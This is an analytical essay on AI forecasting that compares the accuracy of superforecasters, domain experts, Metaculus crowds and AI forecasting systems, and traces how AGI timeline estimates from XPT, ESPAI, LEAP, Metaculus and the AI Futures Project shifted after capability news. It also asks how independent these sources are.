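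In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model. It also reports that Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, respondents predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

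Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that description. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it took its evidence from the panellists' own explanations. Many who gave early dates also argued that an AI victory would mean little. They thought questions about weather, sport and financial data favour machines that can look up large amounts of information. They also noted that new AI systems enter the test every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the superforecasters by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

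The objection to the word "bullish" is fair, but it doesn't change the forecast. The question was about a score on a particular test, and someone who thinks the test overstates AI's abilities has good reason to give an early date. The institute's summary had also said that people disagreed about the milestone's significance, although it left out their reasons.

Good Judgment had a stronger argument about the comparison itself. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the new questions. At that time, the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI.

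That lead disappeared within months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that a system from Cassi AI now ranked above their median forecast on market questions. Across all questions, the institute found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least that large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, so a real difference is more plausible for them.

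The institute describes the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance" and acknowledges that its estimate from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. LEAP's question required AI to beat the superforecasters, so parity may not be enough. But if AI does so soon, the superforecasters' median forecast of 2028 will be the closest of the three, followed by the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033.

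Metaculus has run a direct contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the Pro Forecasters still finished individually ahead of every AI system.

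Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that summer. He works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. He was less sure how well AI would do on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another.

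## How much do the resolved questions prove?

The XPT's AI experts forecast AI benchmark results more accurately than its superforecasters did. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The evidence for preferring either group on AI therefore consists of a few results, nearly all about language models.

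### The 38 questions

The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the median participant and one who beats 57% of the others. Educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, which is about the 3rd percentile.

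Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI was an exception, since MATH scores rose so much between 2022 and 2024 that a prediction of no change would have been badly wrong. Accuracy over all 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of who understands AI.

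Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend line.

In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the superforecasters were closer:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
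|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both climate technology and AI, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress in it, which turned out to be right for AI benchmarks and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the specialists' more accurate AI forecasts are due less to their knowledge of the subject than they seem to be.

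### Four results or one?

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that the first gave to the result, divided by the probability that the second gave. For the XPT's four AI results, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' was 2.3 on MATH, 3.5 on MMLU, 2.2 on QuALITY and 3.7 on the Mathematical Olympiad. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

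2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI would then be more than 98% sure that the experts were.

But all four results may have happened because language models improved faster than expected. If so, the last three results mostly repeat the first, and the four together might be worth little more than one average result. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 2.8 to 1, which would make the same person only 74% sure.

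A made-up example shows why the answer should lie between these two figures. Suppose the experts give rapid progress in language models a 30% chance, and the superforecasters give it 15%. If progress is rapid, the experts think each of the four results has an 80% chance, and the superforecasters think 60%. If it is not, both groups think none of them will happen. Each result then has an overall chance of 24% according to the experts and 9% according to the superforecasters, close to the averages that the two groups really gave. The chance of all four happening is

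- 0.30 × 0.8⁴ = 12.3% for the experts
- 0.15 × 0.6⁴ = 1.9% for the superforecasters

The ratio is about 6 to 1. The results share a cause, which is counted only once, but each result still adds a little evidence because the groups also disagree about what rapid progress would lead to.

The results seem to have been partly related. The same models are tested on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so one good release can raise all three scores. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in AI Digest's survey, where scores on five different benchmarks tended to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Other influences were specific to one test. Extra mathematical training helps much more with MATH than with QuALITY's questions about long passages, and an Olympiad medal depends partly on which problems the organisers set that year.

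Scoring forecasting competitions raises the same problem. If an organiser turns one event into two perfectly correlated ones, that event counts for more in everyone's total. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests that giving each block of related events equal weight may be better. Treating the three language tests as one block and the Olympiad as another gives 2.6 × 3.7, or about 10 to 1. Both this result and the made-up example suggest that the evidence for the experts is moderate, far weaker than 65 to 1.

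These ratios are also rough because they use each group's probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, so the result sets the threshold. A stricter calculation would compare the probability each group placed near the actual score, which requires their full probability curves.

Having many respondents doesn't make up for having few outcomes. People who took AI Digest's survey could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The share of ranges that contained it averaged 77% across seven questions, from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That average is close to the ideal 80% and is based on about 900 ranges. But those ranges cover only seven outcomes, and one surprise, such as the revenue figure, can make dozens of people wrong at once.

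Errors in different years are better evidence, because forecasters could have corrected their approach in between. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think these errors reveal any special problem with forecasting AI. Even if they do, the errors are mainly evidence that most forecasts were too low, and weaker evidence about which source to prefer.

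### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of two sources is fair only if their forecasters answer the same question on the same date with the same information, and the organisers combine the answers in the same way. Even small differences, such as a few weeks of news, can matter. In AI Digest's survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

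The method of combining forecasts can matter just as much. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench results objected that the institute had compared a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. In the XPT, taking a median improved performance by about one standard deviation, so a single forecaster can score well below the median of a group whose members are no better individually.

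| Comparison | Question | Date | Information | How answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts and superforecasters | Same | Same | Same public news | Same |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | Same | Same | Same background | Same |
| Todd and LEAP's panel | Same | Same | Same background | One person against group medians |
| Metaculus and Hypermind, for June 2023 | Same | About a month apart | Different web pages | Each platform's own method |
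| Metaculus in August 2023 and the XPT | Nearly the same | Nine months apart | Metaculus had seen GPT-4 | Similar |
| AI Digest and LEAP on FrontierMath | Nearly the same | About half a year apart | Different starting scores | Similar |
| ESPAI and LEAP on famous maths problems | Different | Eight months apart | Different | Dates against probabilities |

Only the XPT and LEAP comparisons between groups meet all four conditions. Neither includes an open crowd, so the high ranking of Metaculus depends on less fair comparisons. Of these, the Hypermind comparison is the closest to fair, but it covers only two benchmarks in one year.

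The XPT also had few AI experts. For example, only nine gave a date for advanced AI. If those nine were a random sample of AI experts, a 96% confidence interval for the median of the wider group would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. For 33 superforecasters, a similar interval would run only from the 11th-lowest answer to the 23rd. Only five AI experts forecast Bostrom's statement, and even the full range of their answers would have a 6% chance of missing the wider group's median. LEAP's panel is much larger, but few of its questions have resolved.

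### Few chances for optimists to be wrong

The choice of questions favours people who expect rapid progress. Most of the resolved AI questions are about how high a benchmark score will go, and scores have usually risen faster than forecasters expected. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus AI tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Someone who knew nothing about AI but raised every forecast would have beaten both XPT groups on their four AI questions. Raising the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture would have made them even worse.

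A few results do count against optimists. AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and how much public concern about technology would rise. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. The scenario describes what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median expectation. A fairer test would include more questions where slow progress was a serious possibility, such as the spread of household robots or the effect of AI on employment.

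### Does a good short-range record carry over to the long range?

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether XPT participants who made more accurate short-range forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation normally has to be above 0.15 or below −0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which makes a real correlation look smaller:

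observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, and a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI, so the study could have missed a relationship between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk.

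AI Digest's survey avoids that last problem because it was entirely about AI. On its five benchmark questions, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.39 for the gap, so it could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date was about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark gains reveal about progress towards HLMI. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts from either man would not settle that disagreement.

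*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether and when computers might have experiences of their own, tested whether a different kind of accuracy was related to participants' views. Participants predicted how others in their field would answer two of the questions. Of about 50 correlations between this skill and their own views, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The better predictors tended to expect faster growth once digital minds existed. In the XPT, by contrast, people who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of AI risk, but neither result is a good guide to whose views are right.

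There is still a case for trusting people with better short-range records. In geopolitical tournaments, people who forecast well in the past tend to keep doing so, which is why it makes sense to identify superforecasters. Long-range forecasts also depend on earlier developments, so someone who dates AGI to 2060 because progress is slow should move that date if several intermediate steps happen years before they expected. Without track records, readers have to judge the arguments themselves, and four months of argument in the XPT changed few minds.

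The main reply is that forecasting skill may not transfer between fields. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasters in one field are not necessarily superforecasters in another, and that subject experts often forecast poorly even in their own field. Metaculus's record on AI is a mild example. Earlier research described in Open Philanthropy's analysis found that the site's AI forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than its average across all subjects.

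Whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting is even less certain. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, treats this as an open question. It defines long-term forecasts as those more than five years ahead, while all 38 resolved XPT questions looked less than three years ahead. Some of the tournament's organisers had noted the problem before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-range substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

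The subject matter of forecasts may also change as AI becomes more powerful. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people earned strong reputations by extending technical trends, while the future of AI will increasingly depend on politics, economics and culture. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents, but it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. Kokotajlo accepts that he was mostly wrong about propaganda. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, are roughly on track so far, but the scenario also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which did not happen.

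Two works involving the same forecaster are weak evidence for a general rule. But if Nardo is right, superforecasters' records become more relevant, because they come mostly from geopolitical questions. A record on AI benchmarks is more useful for judging forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability than forecasts of how people and governments will respond. Most of the XPT's disagreement about extinction was about the response, since it remained when participants assumed the same date for AGI.

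The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would move someone from even odds between the two groups to 52% for the superforecasters. Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Unlike most benchmark questions, these could provide evidence against the expectation that AI will soon transform the economy.

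## How quickly did each source revise its forecasts after capability news?

Metaculus forecasters revised the most and the fastest. Over roughly a year, ending after GPT-4's release in 2023, their date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier, and two-thirds of that change came before ChatGPT's release. AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. LEAP's panellists raised their expectations more modestly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Nobody has asked the XPT's participants again since October 2022. Part of the difference comes from how often each group was asked and whether the same people answered each time.

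### The dates against the news

Metaculus' harder AGI question has the most continuous record. 80,000 Hours puts its median in 2020 at 50 years away, or about 2070. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. In the table, "Metaculus" means this question and "ESPAI" means HLMI. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

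| When | AI news | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | Chinchilla (March) | Metaculus: mid-2057 |
| Summer 2022 | Minerva (June) | ESPAI: 2060 |
| 31 October 2022 | | Metaculus: 2040. XPT superforecasters' last date for advanced AI: 2060 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Metaculus: October 2031 |
| October 2023 | | ESPAI: 2047 |
| Early 2025 | Reasoning models o1-preview and o3 (late 2024) | Metaculus: about 2031 |
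| Summer 2025 | Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad (July) | LEAP's first wave |
| End of October 2025 | | Metaculus: June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | Metaculus: 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos preview doubles the record on METR's 80% time horizon (May) | LEAP's eighth wave. Sentinel's date for superintelligence: 2031 |
| Mid-2026 | | Metaculus: November 2030 |
| Autumn 2026 | AI solves Millennium Prize problems. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Sentinel: about 2028 |

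A published median forecast can change even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose five people date AGI to 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2060, which gives a median of 2040. If two newcomers join and both say 2030, the median becomes 2035. It would also become 2035 if nobody joined and the person at 2040 switched to 2035, so readers can't tell from the median alone whether forecasters changed their minds or new ones joined.

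Infrequent readings hide something else. A survey that runs once a year shows the total change since the last round, but not whether it happened in the week after ChatGPT or in the months before. The sources differ on both counts:

| Source | How often it gives a reading | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Continuously | Anyone, and the number has grown |
| ESPAI | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Mostly new people each time |
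| XPT | Over four months in 2022 | The same people, with no readings since |
| LEAP | One question repeated after nine months | The same people, apart from dropouts |
| AI Futures Project | About every three months in 2026 | A few named people |
| Sentinel | Occasionally | Five people in spring 2026 |

### The crowd moved before ChatGPT

Hadshar recorded the Metaculus date as 2040 on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. By then the crowd had already made about 17 years of its 26-year revision. The pattern is even clearer on the easier question, about weakly general AI. That date went from October 2042 to 2028 by the end of October 2022, and had moved only two more years, to January 2026, when The Decoder reported it. (The article's summary says this date moved about 25 years in one year. Its own figures make the change about 17 years, and 25 is roughly the change since 2020.)

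ChatGPT may have had little effect on the crowd's forecast at first. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus date of 2039 from 2023. They don't give a month, but the figure probably predates GPT-4, because the median was about 2031 afterwards. If so, the date barely moved in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, then fell by about eight years around the time of GPT-4.

Some of this change may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones revising. The easier question started with about 20 forecasters and had 747 by the time of The Decoder's article. People who joined because of the news probably expected AGI sooner than those who had answered in 2020. There is some evidence that experienced forecasters were also revising. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety, a small team, gave considerably earlier dates in early 2023 than it had in 2022.

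In 2023, the crowd's revised forecast was an even chance that weakly general AI would arrive by January 2026, but the question was still open in mid-2026, with a median of September 2027. This is a minor mistake, since half of all well-judged median dates should pass without the event, and the question has awkward conditions, such as the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Still, it suggests that the crowd had not underreacted on that question by 2023.

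### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Metaculus's median date for general AI moved only 11 months earlier between 2023 and mid-2026, from October 2031 to November 2030, but it had moved later in between. 80,000 Hours wrote in February 2026 that the crowd's 25% and 50% dates had each moved two years later over the previous year, to 2029 and 2033. Most of that delay had happened by the end of October 2025, when Metaculus showed a median of June 2033. By mid-2026 the median was more than two and a half years earlier than that.

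These swings look smaller as probabilities. When a forecaster's probability is spread thinly over many years, a small change in belief can move the median a long way. Drawing straight lines between the published percentiles gives the crowd's approximate chance of general AI by the start of 2031:

| Reading | 25% date | Median | Chance by the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2027 | 2031 | 50% |
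| End of October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | 37% |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | 38% |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | 51% |

The crowd's probability fell by about 13 percentage points and then recovered. Part of the fall needs no explanation beyond the calendar. A forecaster who gives a milestone some chance of arriving this year has to drop that chance when the year ends without it. If the crowd had put 10% on the first year, its chance for the start of 2031 should have become

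(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44

even if nobody had learned anything else. With 5% on the first year, the result would be 47%. The passing of 2025 therefore explains between a quarter and a half of the fall.

The rest could reflect learning, more likely about robotics than about mathematics or language, where AI did well in 2025. The question requires a system that can assemble a model car, and 80,000 Hours notes that robotics was lagging behind other abilities. Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032, only a year before their date for AGI at the time. Someone who had based their AGI forecast on the progress of language models in early 2025 could reasonably have moved to a later date after thinking more about the robotics requirement.

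The recovery in 2026 came either from forecasters responding to news or from a change in who was forecasting, since another few months without general AI should have lowered the chance slightly further. The number of forecasters on the question rose from about 1,800 to about 1,900 between the end of October and mid-2026. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, about 44 new or revised forecasts (the square root of 1,900) can shift the median substantially, so the roughly 100 newcomers alone might have caused the recovery.

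A rough test for noise is to add up the squares of a forecast's changes. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, this total should average p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves, or 0.25 for a starting point of 50%. Forecasts that swing for no reason will exceed this. The squared changes in the table add up to about 0.03, so the crowd did not move suspiciously much, although four readings don't show any smaller swings between them.

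Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in spring 2026, which makes pure noise a less likely explanation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the project's previous forecast, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

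### The researchers' 13 years and 48 years

The change in ESPAI between 2022 and 2023 followed six years in which the HLMI date had hardly moved:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Researchers' expected wait fell by 35% for both HLMI and full automation of labour. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, cutting the wait from 37 years to 24, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, cutting the wait from 142 years to 93. The date by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027, but the wait was already short, so this was also a large proportional change. Metaculus forecasters cut their expected wait for general AI by roughly three-quarters, from about 35 years to less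 than nine, in the year before The Decoder's article.

The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and the 2023 survey from 5 to 24 October, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between them. Grace and colleagues found that the changes in forecasts were statistically significant among respondents who gave dates for set probabilities (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.005 for full automation), so chance differences in who was sampled are unlikely to explain them.

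Most respondents to the 2023 survey had not taken the 2022 one. Even if everyone from 2022 had answered again, they would have made up only 27% of the larger 2023 group. The venues added in 2023 probably had little effect on the results, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar views to the full sample. The researchers' average view seems to have changed, but the survey can't show how many individuals changed their minds, or by how much.

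Researchers revised their nearer forecasts less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median dates moved earlier by one year on average. They moved earlier for 21 tasks but later for 11, despite the capability news between the surveys. Fifteen of 18 tasks still had later dates than in 2016.

Researchers' views about what would follow HLMI barely changed. Both surveys asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance" both times, as it had been in 2016. Researchers evidently came to expect human-level AI sooner without becoming more convinced that it would speed up its own development.

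The six-year gap between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys may hide other changes. The forecast date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the separate 2019 survey of AI researchers found earlier dates for many milestones than the 2016 survey had. Researchers may have moved their forecasts earlier and then back again before 2022. Slow publication adds to the problem, since AI Impacts published researchers' December 2024 answers only in 2026, by which time AI progress had overtaken some of their forecast dates.

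### What the same people said nine months apart

LEAP has the best evidence on changed minds because it asked the same people the same question twice. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists spread their probability over Nate Silver's ten-level scale for AI's importance in 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average level that each group expected:

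| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from electricity to agriculture. The superforecasters changed their forecasts by nearly twice as much, which halved the gap between them and the experts. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought a technology of the decade was the likeliest outcome. By 2026, the largest group (43%) chose a technology of the century. The share of experts who considered a technology of the century most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

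Individual changes also partly cancel out in the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer after the same nine months of news, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some of these changes may be due to carelessness, since few people will remember how they divided 100% among ten levels nine months earlier.

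The comparison includes only people who answered both surveys, roughly two-thirds of the 400 or so experts and superforecasters who took part in LEAP's first three waves. It covers only their views on AI's importance. LEAP asked for an AGI date in the eighth wave but not in the first, so nobody knows how far its members' dates moved over the same period.

The XPT's forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they can't show any response to it, but writers still cite them alongside current ones. 80,000 Hours lists the XPT superforecasters' 25% date of 2047 or 2048 in the same review as Metaculus' figures for February 2026, though it warns that they gave that date before ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's estimates of extinction risk in a journal article from October 2025. Comparing a three-year-old forecast with a live one can make superforecasters look slow to learn when nobody has asked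 them again.

During the four-month tournament, the forecasters substantially raised their predictions for the MATH benchmark but hardly changed their estimates of extinction risk, about which no comparable evidence emerged.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project and Sentinel made the sharpest recent revisions. On 16 August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, on 10 November, the whole team's forecast had moved to 2027.

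The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

To work out what the news implied, the team kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the futures that had reached 1.7 by November had grown faster than that. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

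This is an unusually open way to revise a forecast, but it depends heavily on one uncertain number. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the historical rate, AI's own contribution would be about 1.24 if it accounted for 80% of the increase, which is barely above the figure the team used for May. The model also gave its main new evidence less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

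Sentinel's revision is harder to interpret. In spring 2026 Sentinel asked its forecasters when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. The five forecasters' median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, which made the group's median 2031. By the time of Croxton's article on 19 November, the group's date was about 2028.

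The median of five forecasts is the third-earliest. If the same five people answered again and the median moved from 2031 to about 2028, at least three of them must now say about 2028 or earlier. The forecasters at 2030, 2030 and 2031 could have moved their dates two or three years earlier while those at 2038 and 2050 didn't change theirs. A three-year change in the median therefore doesn't show that the sceptics moved.

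Sentinel also mistakenly published its spring figure as 2039 before correcting it to 2031. Comparing the uncorrected figure with the November one gives a revision of 11 years instead of three.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects several newspaper articles that made similar mistakes about its revisions. Some attributed the default forecast on its website to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's assumptions. The project also admits that it hadn't made its old medians or its new *mode*, the single most likely year, easy to find. The mode of an AGI forecast usually comes before the median, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Comparing an old mode with a new median would therefore show a delay even if the forecaster's views hadn't changed.

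### What a good revision would look like

A forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, but is sure they will raise it to 50% after seeing next year's models, should say 50% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. A source whose forecasts keep moving the same way has probably been reacting too little to news.

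By this standard the Metaculus crowd did badly before 2023. Its dates went from about 2070 to 2057, 2040 and 2031, and anyone who had noticed the trend could have beaten the crowd by giving an earlier date. Since then the crowd's dates have moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each direction were equally likely, three moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the team has been reacting too slowly.

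The size of a revision should also match how strongly the news supports one view over another. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance, and a new result is three times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. The odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, so the chance of fast progress should rise to 56%. A famous release that everyone expected should change a forecast very little. That may be why ChatGPT's release changed Metaculus forecasts less than the news of spring and summer 2022 did, since people who followed language models closely had already seen much of what the models could do.

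Metaculus' recent record comes closest to a good series of revisions. The question's wording is fixed, the forecast can change within a day, and since 2023 it has moved in both directions by plausible amounts. Its weakness is that the median can move either because new people join or because existing forecasters change their minds. Metaculus could fix much of this by publishing a second median, limited to people who had forecast both before and after a major release. LEAP avoids the problem by comparing the same people, but its readings are nine months apart, which is too long to link a change to any particular event. The AI Futures Project explains its reasons best, though it represents the views of only a few people, and its headline milestone changed during the year from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

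## Are these sources independent of one another?

The sources are only partly independent. Some people forecast for two or three of them, most forecasters look at the same benchmark results and company announcements, and some adjust their answers after reading other published forecasts. If two sources agree for one of these reasons, the second adds little evidence to the first. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly their errors are correlated, so any allowance for overlap is a matter of judgement.

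### Shared members

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that all 11 sceptics in its 2023 adversarial collaboration came from the XPT, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Their final median of 0.12% is therefore not independent evidence that superforecasters consider the risk small.

The Forecasting Research Institute also finds its superforecasters in one place. Those in the XPT had earned the title in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Murphy and colleagues recruited LEAP's through Good Judgment Inc., the company that keeps the list, and 60 of the 67 people they invited took part. There seems to be no public count of how many had also been in the XPT. If the pool had 200 active members (a guess) and both studies drew from it at random, about 27 people would be in both:

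89 × 60 / 200 = 26.7

The true number of shared members could be higher, because someone who enjoyed one long forecasting project is more likely to accept another. Each shared member's errors affect both panels' averages. If different people's errors were unrelated, 27 shared members would give the two panels' average forecasts an error correlation of 27 / √(89 × 60), or about 0.37.

Among the other sources, the known overlap is a few people. At least one person forecast in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT. Eli Lifland entered Hypermind's contest, belonged to Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Epoch AI names Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th, as well-known forecasters among the 421 people who took AI Digest's survey. Three AI Futures Project staff also took the survey.

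| Sources | Who is in both | Known number |
|---|---|---|
| XPT and the adversarial collaboration | The sceptics | All 11 |
| XPT and LEAP | Superforecasters | No count |
| XPT and Hypermind | One participant who mentioned it | At least 1 |
| AI Digest and the AI Futures Project | Project staff | At least 3 of 421 |
| ESPAI and LEAP | Authors at leading AI conferences | No count |
| Metaculus and any of the panels | Unknown | No count |

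A shared member matters more in a small group than in a large one. The five named people in AI Digest's survey are about 1% of its respondents, and removing all five would move the median by at most three places in a ranking of 421 answers. In a team as small as Samotsvety, one person's opinion can shift the joint forecast noticeably, so the dates from Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project are less independent than they appear.

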